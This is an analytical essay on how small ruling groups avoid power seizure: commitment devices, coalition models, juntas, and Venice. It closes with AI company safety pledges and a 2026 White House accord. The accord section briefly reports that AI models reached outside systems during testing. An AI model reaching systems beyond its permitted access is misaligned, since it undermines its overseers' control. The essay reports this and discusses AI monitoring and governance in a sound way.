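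*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared commitment devices with reciprocity directly, although its players could not read each other's code. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four social dilemmas. In one condition, they could hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. A typical useful plan is to cooperate on everyone's behalf if all the players delegate, and to defect on behalf of those who delegated if anyone does not. In another condition, they could accept a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

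The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column gives the results after the models that scored better had gradually replaced the others.

| | Mixed group of models | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No device, one round** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repeated play with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **Repeated play with changing partners and known records** | 23–32% | – |
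| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contract** | 80% | 100% |

Without a device, all the models except the much older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Both the mediator and the contract did better than repeated play in the mixed group. But the weaker models often failed to use them, and GPT-4o got only 24 per cent of the possible gain with a mediator. The experiment shows that players can make good use of a reliable device. It does not show that they could build one, because the software carried out every plan and payment perfectly.

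### Is this only enforcement moved earlier?

A sceptic can object that these devices are still enforcement. A member who stands to lose a deposit holds back from defecting for the same reason as one who expects a fine. The group chose the penalty and made it large enough to deter. The matching program defects against every program that isn't a copy of itself, which looks a lot like punishment. Someone deciding whether to defect has no reason to care if a person or a machine will inflict the loss.

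But it makes a big difference to everyone else. When a penalty is automatic, nobody has to sacrifice anything to impose it, so the second-order free-rider problem doesn't arise. Nobody has to be willing to carry it out after the damage is done, when forgiveness might suit everyone better. And when a deposit is destroyed automatically, there is nobody to bribe, whereas a citizen in Cason and Mui's experiment could take a bribe.

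A deposit counts as enforcement only if someone can decide whether the defector loses it. Likewise, a conditional program is not enforcement once nobody can withdraw or edit it. If Ann can still change her program after reading Bob's, she has only made a threat, and carrying it out would be enforcement.

Split keys rely even less on enforcement. A member who tries to open the lock alone fails but loses nothing, so split keys stop even someone who would accept any penalty. The other keyholder still has to decide whether to join a seizure, but doesn't have to decide whether to punish one.

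Requiring several keys can greatly reduce the danger. Suppose each of the five people who share the arsenal has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to take part in a seizure, independently of the others. If any one of them can use the arsenal alone, the chance that at least one is willing is 41 per cent. If using it takes three keys, the chance that at least three are willing is under 1 per cent. In practice their choices wouldn't be independent, since an ambitious member would try to recruit the others. Requiring all five keys would make seizure harder still, but then any member could block a legitimate use, and one lost key would disable the arsenal.

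Commitment devices therefore offer a way around the argument that a group cannot do without enforcement. The sceptic is still right that an automatic penalty works through fear of loss, so a group held together by deposits is not relying on loyalty. A device may also depend on enforcement indirectly. If guards protect the lock only because somebody would punish them for leaving their posts, the group still needs punishment.

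### Agreements with nothing behind them

Some researchers have used evolutionary models to find out how much an agreement needs a penalty or reward behind it. In these models, simulated players follow fixed strategies and tend to copy whoever earns more, so an agreement survives only if the players who honour it earn at least as much as those who don't.

*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) simulates 100 players who meet in pairs. Each pair can first make a non-binding commitment, which reduces both players' payoffs. Each player then cooperates, defects or leaves. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If either player leaves, both get a fixed payoff between 0 and 1.

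Players were more willing to commit when they were free to leave. But cooperation fell almost to zero if committing cost anything, and most players left whenever leaving paid reasonably well. The agreement did not change the payoffs, so a player who accepted it and then defected still earned 2 when playing against a cooperator.

Cooperation recovered when an institution rewarded committed players for cooperating, at a rate of about 0.75 or more. That threshold is somewhat less than the 1 point a player gains by cheating. When the institution instead rewarded every committed player who didn't defect, some players committed, left straight away and collected the reward.

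In other models, a player who breaks an agreement must compensate the partner. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (Ogbo, Elgarig and Han, 2020) reviews these models and concludes that a commitment raises cooperation only if it is sufficiently enforced and its benefits outweigh what players give up to arrange it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the compensation would have to exceed the 2 points a player gains by cheating (5 instead of 3). Each player would also have to give up less than 2 points to arrange the agreement, because that is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection (3 instead of 1).

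Ogbo and colleagues extend the idea to coordination problems. Two firms do best by adopting different technologies, but both want the more profitable one. Suppose the better technology earns 5 and the other earns 3, and the firm that proposes the deal pays 0.4 to arrange it. If that firm takes the better technology and pays its partner 0.8, both end up with 3.8. A firm that broke this deal would end up competing with the other over the same technology, so penalties matter less here and dividing the profits fairly matters more.

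The simulated players respond only to their payoffs, which is why these results seem to clash with the experiments in which people kept their promises although nobody could punish them. The models show what happens to an agreement when nobody feels bound by it, or when people who feel bound are gradually replaced by people who don't. A group of five who chose each other carefully may be far from that situation, but a government or company whose leaders rise by outcompeting their rivals may be closer to it.

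### Agreeing on a device

Even people who can make fully binding commitments may use them badly. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, proved that players who can promise each other payments that depend on what they do often fail to reach an efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. This happens even though the promises are public and enforceable and everybody knows everything about the game. Economists had widely believed that such players would bargain their way to efficiency.

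In their example, two people each decide whether to contribute to something they both use. If both contribute, they get 2 each, and if neither does, they get nothing. If only one contributes, the contributor loses 1 and the other gets 4. Suppose each promises to pay the other 2.1 for contributing. A person who stopped contributing would then gain 2 but lose the 2.1 payment, so both contribute and the problem seems solved.

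But Ann can do better with a different promise. She commits to pay Bob so much if she contributes that everyone knows she won't, and offers him 1.1 if he contributes alone. Bob now gets 0.1 by contributing and nothing otherwise, so he contributes. Ann ends up with 2.9 instead of 2, but the total falls from 4 to 3. Bob has the same incentive to change his own promise to gain an advantage over Ann.

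The outcome depends on the rules for making offers. Jackson and Wilkie find that side payments work better with three or more players, which is encouraging for the five. *Alternate contracts for side payments* shows that two players are more likely to reach an efficient outcome if they take turns making offers. CoopEval also avoided the problem by requiring players to accept a contract before it took effect, so Ann could not impose hers on Bob.

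Timing causes trouble too. Suppose two people have to divide 10 points, and each can publicly and irrevocably demand a share. If Ann demands 9 first, Bob does best to accept 1. Knowing this, Bob will want to make his demand first. If each demands 9 before hearing from the other, the demands add up to more than 10 and both may get nothing.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that parties who care only about consequences will race to commit, because those who commit later have to adapt to what the others have already done. They therefore bind themselves before they have thought carefully or learned much about each other. Well-meant commitments can also conflict. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of what counts as bullying differ slightly, so when they meet they are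 locked into a war that neither wanted.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is serious, and formal work gives some reason for hope. In the bargaining model of *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), both players get nothing in any period in which their commitments conflict, and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. But the model has equilibria in which patient players lose very little to conflict, provided that making a commitment lowers their payoffs only slightly. A 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed a general solution for superintelligent AI. Its author soon found a flaw that may be fatal, but still thinks the method could keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

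The five could avoid a race by agreeing that no commitment counts until all of them have accepted it. But a member could still make a secret commitment beforehand and reveal it at the meeting.

### Keeping a device working

A conditional commitment can respond only to what it detects. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what their program does without changing what the other program detects, the only equilibria are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player would replace their cooperative program with one that looks the same to the other program but defects. Testing the program on examples doesn't fully solve this, because it can behave well on the tests and differently elsewhere.

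They also simulated programs that get partial information about each other. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least an 80 per cent probability to facing a program it was meant to cooperate with. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's program, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became possible, and every simulated population reached it. Programs with a 50 per cent threshold could cooperate once the information removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty, while those with a 100 per cent threshold needed complete transparency.

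People are much harder to read than programs, as Gauthier's recognition condition suggested. A device can avoid this problem by monitoring something simpler than intentions, such as whether a door has opened. It then works only as well as its sensors, and a deposit is useless against a breach nobody detects.

The members may also undo the device together. If all five agree to remove the lock, no member has betrayed another, though people outside the group might have been relying on it. The greater danger is that they will cancel a penalty just when it falls due. If a breach would trigger a response that harms all five, they would all prefer to switch it off after a breach, and a member who foresees this has little reason to fear the penalty. To deter anyone, the device has to keep working even when all five want to stop it, but then they can't stop it if a faulty sensor sets it off.

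Finally, somebody has to supply the device. In the draft paper *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) proposes a protocol that always leads to an efficient outcome, but also asks where commitment devices come from. Jackson and Wilkie assume that a third party such as a court can observe what people do and make them pay. Most of the other devices that Dafoe and colleagues describe also depend on outside support, such as a trusted authority or secure hardware. The five have no court above them, so they would have to guard the device themselves or trust the people who built it, any of whom might have kept a way to bypass it.

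## Why a ruling group is the hard case

A ruling group is hard to hold together partly because it has no outside enforcer. A member who seizes all the power also makes a very large gain at once, and he can then remove anyone who might have retaliated. And the members' shares of power change over time, so an agreement that suits them all today may not suit them in five years.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik bases his account of dictatorship on the premise that no one can enforce agreements between a dictator and his allies, so violence is their final way of settling disputes. The allies can't easily create an enforcer, because anyone strong enough to punish all of them would be the new ruler.

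Elites sometimes submit to the law. In *A Theory of Equality Before the Law*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2018) model an elite that can punish everyone else but is itself exempt from punishment. Its members contribute less to the common good because they are exempt, so ordinary people gain less from cooperating and contribute less too. If the elite lets the law punish its own members, everybody works harder, and the elite may end up better off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply the model to nineteenth-century Japan, whose leaders disarmed the samurai and ended their legal privileges when they needed the whole country's effort against foreign threats. AI might one day allow a ruling group to do without other people's effort, and such a group would not have this reason to accept the law.

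The power to remove rivals undermines the threat to stop cooperating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that threat works because a player who cheats gets the payoff of 5 only once. If cheating also removed the other player, and the cheat kept getting 5 in every round, cheating would beat cooperation no matter how patient the cheat was.

Changes in power can cause trouble before they happen. Suppose Ann, one of the five who share control of the arsenal, would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight today, but expects that to fall to 10 per cent within a year as the others grow stronger. She also expects them to cut her share of the benefits to a tenth to match, which gives her a reason to fight now for a 30 per cent chance of everything. The others could promise to let her keep a full fifth, but in a year they would have both the strength and a reason to break that promise.

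### When a bid for sole power pays

Suppose control of the arsenal is worth 100 points and each of the five members has an equal share, worth 20. A member who tries to seize it gets 100 if he succeeds and nothing if he fails. If his chance of success is *p*, the attempt is worth 100*p* on average. That is more than his share whenever *p* is above 20 per cent, so trying can be worthwhile even when he will probably fail.

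Accomplices improve a plot's chance of success but take a share of the prize. Two plotters who would split the prize equally need a chance of success above 40 per cent for the plot to be worthwhile, and three need one above 60 per cent. If the five are equally strong and a plot's chance of success equals the plotters' share of the group's total strength, each of these plots breaks even. A small advantage, such as surprise, is then enough to make any of them worthwhile.

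These figures assume that a member values 100 points five times as much as 20. A member who already has all the money and influence he can use may value sole control only twice as much as his present share, so he would need a chance of success above 50 per cent. If the fighting would destroy half of what the five control, a member who values every point equally would need a chance above 40 per cent.

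Fear lowers the chance of success at which a bid looks better than waiting. If Ann thinks there is an even chance that the others will soon throw her out, her share is worth only 10 points to her, and a bid with an 11 per cent chance of success looks better than waiting. If the others realise this, they have more reason to throw her out.

Evidence from actual coups supports the idea that plotters respond to their odds. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular changes of leader, finds that the expected chance of success significantly affects whether anyone attempts a coup. Military regimes are particularly vulnerable.

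### A group held together by force alone

A ruling group can be stable even if nobody in it keeps a promise. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) shows this with a model in which each member has a fixed amount of power, such as a number of guns. Any coalition with more than half of the group's total power can permanently remove everyone else. The survivors can then remove some of their own members in the same way. When nobody wants to remove anyone else, the remaining members divide the prize in proportion to their power.

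In this model, two people can share power only if they are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger one removes the other. Three people can share power even if they are unequal. Suppose they have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The members with 4 and 5 could together remove the one with 3, but then the member with 5 would remove the one with 4 and take everything. The member with 4 foresees this and refuses to take part. Every other pair faces the same problem, and nobody is strong enough to act alone, so all three stay.

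A fourth member now joins with a power of 10. He can't defeat the other three together, since their combined power is 12. He could offer to join one or two of them against the rest, but he is stronger than any two of them combined, so he would remove his partners afterwards. The three are safer with each other, so they remove him.

He would have done better with fewer guns. If he had irrevocably given up enough to be left with 4.5, he could have formed a stable trio with the members who had 3 and 4. Those two would prefer him to the member with 5, because a weaker partner takes a smaller share of the prize. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that people may want to disarm to commit themselves to not overpowering their partners. Strength isn't always a handicap, however. With powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the three strongest form a stable group and remove the weakest.

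In this model, the five are unstable if their powers are nearly equal. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a group of near-equals is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15. Suppose the five have powers of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The three weakest have 33 between them and the other two have 27, so the three can remove the two. That trio would be stable, and each member would have a much larger share than before, with the weakest going from 17 to 30 per cent.

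Seven members of nearly equal strength are safe because three of them are too weak to remove the other four, and any group of four, five or six that took over would break up. But if one of the seven dies, some trio among the remaining six will be strong enough to remove the rest. Under majority rule, adding or losing a single member always makes a stable group unstable. A change in strength can do the same. If the member with strength 5 in the original trio grew to 8, he could remove the members with strengths 3 and 4 together.

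Requiring a larger majority doesn't always help, because a rule that protects small coalitions can make larger ones less secure. Suppose removing people took 58 per cent of the group's power instead of just over half. In a pair with powers of 3 and 4, the stronger member has only 57 per cent, so the pair would now be stable. Together they have just over 58 per cent of the power in the trio of 3, 4 and 5, so they could safely remove the member with 5.

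The trio of 3, 4 and 5 doesn't rely on enforcement. If 4 helped to remove 3, then 5 would remove 4 out of greed, not to punish disloyalty. Each member holds back because he would be next. This is a kind of common interest, but it depends entirely on the balance of force, and it doesn't protect anyone whose removal would leave a stable group behind.

Real members also know much less than the members in this model, where everyone can see exactly how strong the others are and the stronger side always wins. Doubt about who would win might make them more cautious or lead one of them to attack by mistake.

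### Watching the strongest member

Most ruling groups have a leader, and the main danger is usually that he will take more than his share. In Svolik's account, his allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow him. The leader can weaken that threat by gathering power in small steps, because his allies are often unsure whether he is breaking the agreement and whether a rebellion would succeed.

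For example, suppose an ally gets 20 points by putting up with the leader, 30 if a rebellion succeeds and nothing if it fails. She will rebel only if the chance of success is above two thirds. The leader starts promoting loyal officers, and each promotion lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. If the chance starts at 80 per cent, three promotions lower it to 65 per cent. Her threat to rebel is then no longer credible, though no single promotion was worth rebelling over.

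Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still threaten the leader, and "established" once they can't. Stalin and Mao's colleagues could restrain them at first, but eventually nobody could. Svolik expects this transition to be rare because most leaders who attempt it will provoke a rebellion first, but he expects it to keep happening in all kinds of dictatorship.

Councils and committees can help a ruler's allies by letting them see what he is doing. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, model a ruler who has promised his allies a share of the benefits of power. In bad years there is nothing to share. When only the ruler can see the accounts, the allies can't tell a bad year from theft, so to deter theft they have to threaten to rebel whenever he doesn't pay. Even an honest ruler will then face rebellions. A council that reviews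 the accounts lets the allies rebel only when he has cheated, which makes honest rule more valuable to him.

Suppose half of all years are bad, the allies' share is 30 per cent of the benefits in a good year, and a rebellion would succeed half the time. The ruler then keeps his promise only if his discount factor is at least 0.75 without a council, or at least 0.63 with one. A ruler with a discount factor of 0.7 would therefore cheat his allies unless they had a council.

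If the ruler then becomes so strong that a rebellion would succeed only one time in five, the threshold with a council rises to 0.81, and he cheats his allies even though they can see it. A council makes the allies' threat of rebellion more precise, but it can't replace that threat.

The threat also depends on the allies acting together. In the model, each ally privately estimates how much a challenger would give her. She joins him if her estimate is above a threshold, which is the fraction of allies needed for success times the total of what the ruler pays her and what a failed rebellion would cost her. If the ruler pays her 20 and failure would cost her 40, she has to expect more than 30 from the challenger when half the allies are needed, and more than 48 when four fifths are needed.

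Boix and Svolik conclude that rebellions depend mainly on the balance of power, and that shared expectations matter less when the stakes are so high. Singh's interviews with coup participants suggest the opposite, since the plotters succeeded by persuading people that they had already won. Both could be right about different stages. The balance of power influences whether anyone dares to start a coup, while expectations can decide how it ends once soldiers have only hours to choose a side.

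Data on dictatorships since 1950 fit the claim about councils, if legislatures are taken as a measure of them. Leaders with a legislature stayed in office for an average of 8.5 years, compared with 6.1 for those without one. After allowing for differences in wealth, type of regime and other factors, Boix and Svolik estimate that having a legislature cut the risk of a coup to about an eighth of what it would otherwise have been. Legislatures may not explain all of this difference, because dictators who took power by force tended to abolish them, and the evenly balanced coalitions that sustain a legislature may also discourage coups.

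### How dictators and juntas lose power

Dictators have more to fear from their colleagues than from the public. Svolik collected data on the 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional process such as an election. The table covers the 303 whose removal he could classify.

| What removed the leader | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
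| Insiders from the government, army or inner circle | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The figures show that insiders often carry out their threats, but not how often the threats worked, because the table omits leaders who behaved well out of fear and died in office. It also omits established autocrats who died of natural causes, such as Stalin, whose colleagues could no longer threaten him.

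Juntas are the closest historical match for the five, since a few commanders share power and each may control part of the armed forces. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014), in *Military Rule*, distinguish between military regimes, in which a group of senior officers can limit the dictator, and military strongmen, whom other officers can't restrain. Although armies train people to obey and punish those who don't, military regimes survive for less time than democracies or other kinds of dictatorship. They also lose their leaders more often, mostly to fellow officers.

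Military regimes tend to end peacefully, however. Officers value the unity of the armed forces, and when political quarrels threaten it they often negotiate a return to the barracks, where they still have careers. Strongmen cling to power, perhaps because they are more likely to face exile, prison or assassination if they lose it. This suggests that a ruling group is safer if its members can return to a tolerable life after giving up power.

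Officers often insist that the general who becomes dictator retire from active duty, so that he can't become a strongman by using promotions and dismissals to control the others. In Chile, General Pinochet remained on active duty, and Geddes and colleagues recount that 16 years of control over army careers gave him a highly loyal force. After the junta's four members seized power in 1973, they had an informal understanding that the presidency would rotate among them, but Pinochet kept it. In 1978 he dismissed the head of the air force, who had opposed him. The other commanders still retained some influence, and when Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule in 1988, they refused to help him ignore the result.

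The threat of rebellion may restrain a leader until a rebellion fails, as happened in Libya. Muammar Gaddafi came to power in 1969 and at first governed through a council of twelve officers. In 1975 some of its members tried to overthrow him. The failed coup exposed his opponents and left the survivors too weak to resist. He reduced the council to five, abolished it in 1977, and gave sensitive military posts to members of his own tribe.

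According to Democracy Digest's *The new dictators*, the share of dictatorships dominated by one person rose from 23 per cent in 1988 to 40 per cent by about 2016. Some of this increase may reflect the disappearance of other types of dictatorship after the Cold War, so the figures don't measure how often a group that shares power comes to be dominated by one member.

### Does power have to concentrate?

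Some economists think a self-governing group has good reason to put one person in charge. Ferreira and Li (2024), in *Governance and Management of Autonomous Organizations*, study a team that can't rely on outside enforcement. Each member is tempted to leave the work to the others. The team can give members a "whip", the power to monitor and punish colleagues, and has to decide how many whips to have and who should hold them.

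The team does best with a single whip that never changes hands. If two members each had a whip, neither would dare to punish the other for fear of retaliation. The whip should stay with one member because she has to work too, and nobody can punish her for slacking. She works only if she would otherwise lose a privileged future. If keeping her working took an expected 60 of every 100 future points, the team could promise that share to one permanent holder, but not to each of two members who took turns, since each would get about 50 over time.

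Ferreira and Li conclude that a group generally can't have autonomy, decentralised power and efficiency at once. They suggest this helps explain why blockchain organisations, which run on automatic contracts and were meant to have no central authority, often drift towards central management.

The result depends on two assumptions that a ruling group may not satisfy. The first is that the team can bind itself to its rules about the whip, so the holder can't use the whip to rewrite them. The second is that badly treated members can leave, which hurts the holder because she needs their work. If one of the five handed over her access to the arsenal, she would have neither protection. The model therefore supports having a manager much more strongly than it supports trusting her with decisive force.

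In *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, Papazyan (2025) explains how power might concentrate even if nobody intends it to. Rivals repeatedly compete for resources, and each must keep spending to maintain the power that gives it a chance of winning. Closely matched rivals in a small group may all keep spending, so none gets ahead. But as the group grows, each has less to gain from keeping up.

In Papazyan's model, if a small increase in power raises a person's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points against a single equal rival, the same increase adds 1.6 points in a group of five equals and 0.9 in a group of ten. If keeping up is worthwhile only when it adds at least 1 point, the group of five will stay level and the group of ten won't. Once someone gets ahead, the gap can widen, because the leader has more reason to keep building power and the others have more reason to give up. If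 one of five rivals has a 40 per cent chance of winning and the others have 15 per cent each, the same increase adds 2.4 points for the leader and only 1.3 for anyone else.

Papazyan finds that equality always becomes unstable once a group exceeds some size, but a small enough oligarchy can last. This is more hopeful for the five than the coalition model, in which three of them remove the other two. The results differ mainly because Papazyan's rivals compete individually, and whoever loses one contest can enter the next. If the five can form coalitions and remove each other permanently, the coalition model describes them better.

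### Five ruling groups compared

Few historical cases show how well one way of aligning a ruling group works by itself, because most ruling groups have relied on several at once. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each of five arrangements relied on penalties and rewards, convention, shared commitment and commitment devices.

| | Penalties and rewards | Convention | Shared commitment | Devices | What ended it |
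|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Argentina's junta, 1976–83** | Strong | Some | Some | Little | A lost war |
| **Chinese term limits, 1982–2018** | Some | Strong | Little | Little | One leader outgrew his colleagues |
| **Soviet collective leadership, 1953–91** | Strong | Some | Some | Little | Reform and the collapse of the state |
| **Mexico's single-term presidency, from 1929** | Strong | Strong | Little | Little | Still in force, though the ruling party lost power in 2000 |
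| **Venice, 1297–1797** | Strong | Strong | Some | Strong | Foreign conquest |

In Argentina, the heads of the army, navy and air force took power together and divided government posts equally among the three services. The army was by far the largest, so the equal division was a convention that gave the other two more than their military strength required. The officers also shared a hatred of the left and responsibility for thousands of killings, which gave them all a reason to fear civilian rule. But each service held back mainly because the others had weapons too. The junta lasted seven years and had four presidents. General Galtieri pushed out his predecessor in December 1981 and invaded the Falkland Islands the following April. After Britain defeated Argentina that June, his fellow generals removed him, and the navy and air force temporarily withdrew from the junta. The last military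 president handed power to an elected one in 1983.

China's 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms. The more important post of party leader had only an informal limit. Svolik argues that the limits worked for Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao because each led one of two evenly matched coalitions and was only first among equals. The limits had not restrained Deng Xiaoping, who dominated the country without holding either post. Svolik wrote before Xi Jinping became leader, and what followed fits his theory well. Xi's campaign against corruption brought down several very senior politicians and generals. In March 2018 the legislature abolished the presidential limit by 2,958 votes to two, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader. The informal limit had made it easy for everyone to see that he was staying on past the usual time, but by then nobody was in a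 position to stop him.

The Soviet leaders who survived Stalin had seen one man escape their control. Boix and Svolik describe how the Politburo, the party's highest committee, kept its formal rules during Stalin's last years but became an instrument of his personal rule. When illness kept him away from Moscow, a smaller group of his deputies resumed regular meetings, holding 39 in 1950, 38 in 1951 and 42 in 1952. The rules they used became a basis for collective leadership after his death. The committee's recovery as soon as Stalin weakened is useful evidence that his strength had caused its decline.

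Penalties were the main restraint on Soviet leaders after Stalin died in 1953. His successors had Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, arrested and shot that year. In 1957 a majority of the leadership tried to remove Nikita Khrushchev because they suspected him of planning to get rid of several of them. He defeated them by appealing to the larger Central Committee, but he didn't have them killed, and one of them, Vyacheslav Molotov, became ambassador to Mongolia. In 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him and gave him a pension. Sparing the losers made plots less risky to join, but it probably prevented more plots than it encouraged, because a member who lost an argument didn't have to seize power to save his life.

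Mexico had more than fifty presidents in its first four decades of independence, and many of them gained or lost office by force. Its 1917 constitution barred presidents from re-election, but Álvaro Obregón had the rule relaxed so that he could run again. An assassin killed him in 1928 before he could take office. According to Boix and Svolik, no remaining strongman could easily seize power, and the outgoing president, Plutarco Calles, used this rough balance to bring the factions into a single party. About a quarter of the army rebelled in 1929 and lost. Mexico restored the full ban on re-election in 1933, and afterwards presidents left office every six years.

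The party rewarded politicians who waited their turn, since each new president had a great many jobs to hand out. The fixed date also made the convention unusually clear, so a president who tried to stay would have been breaking a rule everyone knew, just when ambitious politicians across the country wanted his job. Until that date he kept enormous power, including the power to choose the party's next candidate, so the arrangement limited how long a president could rule far more than what he could do.

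Venice lasted longest and relied most on commitment devices. From 1297 the republic restricted membership of its Great Council to certain families, whose men shared out the important offices. To choose a doge, the head of state, the council alternated between drawing lots and voting until it had forty-one electors, at least twenty-five of whom had to agree. This procedure made bribes and threats largely useless instead of punishing them, because no faction could know in advance who would be in the final group.

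The Venetians also used penalties. A doge swore to many restrictions, and from the sixteenth century on, officials examined his conduct after his death and could fine his heirs. When Doge Marino Faliero plotted to make himself prince in 1355, the Council of Ten, a committee responsible for state security, had him beheaded. Its members served for one year and couldn't be re-elected immediately. The power to punish therefore kept changing hands, contrary to what follows from Ferreira and Li's model.

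The five could copy the drawing of lots and the short terms, but not the number of people involved. The Great Council had more than a thousand noble members for most of its history, so anyone trying to become a prince had to win over or defeat a great many people who would lose if he succeeded. A small circle of rich families often dominated the government, but none ever took it over. In May 1797, with Napoleon's army at the edge of the lagoon, the Great Council voted to abolish itself.

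## Pledges among the companies and states that lead in AI

Only a few companies can build the most capable AI systems. Since 2023 they have repeatedly promised to build them carefully, and the American and Chinese governments have reached some loose understandings. Almost none of these promises carries a penalty for breaking it, so they are a present-day test of whether shared commitments restrain people with unusual power.

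Governments can still make laws for the companies, so the companies are not a ruling group. But the US federal government has mostly trusted their pledges. The American and Chinese governments are closer to being ruling groups, because no higher authority governs them.

### What the companies could show for their promises

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, and guard their model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.

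Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if something it published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, at 13 per cent.

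All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and eleven companies scored zero on guarding their model weights. These results suggest that companies kept the promises that were easiest to keep, although a zero means that the researchers found no public proof, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some high scores are also misleading. The companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-made images and sound, partly because those that make neither got full marks.

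The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, scored 74 per cent on average, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. Regular contact may have helped them keep their word, as it did in laboratory experiments on promises. But they are also among the biggest AI developers, and the commitments may have suited their business better. The scores also do not show what any company would have done without a pledge.

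At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Four more companies joined later, and by the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. Outsiders can check whether a framework exists, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the company follows it.

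It is also unclear what happens if a company breaks its pledge. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the safety details only weeks later. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments, and the matter ended there.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have since made their safety policies depend partly on what their competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the decision, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. If every company adopted this rule, the least careful one could still lower the standard for all the others.

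In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. Its new policy separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe.

That argument may well be right, but the same reasoning makes a social dilemma hard to escape, because each company can truthfully say that its own restraint achieves little while the others carry on.

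A promise to act if everyone else does is a reasonable answer to this problem, as long as the condition has some chance of being met. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, describes Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, in June 2026, as applying only if every rival did the same, and so never having to be kept. If a company had four rivals, each independently 80 per cent likely to slow down, all four would do so only 41 per cent of the time. These pledges also aren't binding, because the company judges for itself whether the condition has been met and can change its policy at any time.

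### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of protection: each will monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing, which gave the companies another reason to sign.

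Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor without violating the accord.

### Proposals to slow down

Two weeks earlier, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow AI progress so that safety work can keep up. He says Anthropic was founded partly to start a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. The political communication scholar Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race at the time, and questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. A general slowdown does tend to benefit whoever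 is ahead, but that doesn't make it a bad idea.

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had put off training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it in research on more capable successors. He called for a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

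Unlike the June pledge, these steps don't depend on rivals. But as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and Anthropic decides when the work on security and alignment is good enough. Its two-week wait doesn't cover safety research, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research.

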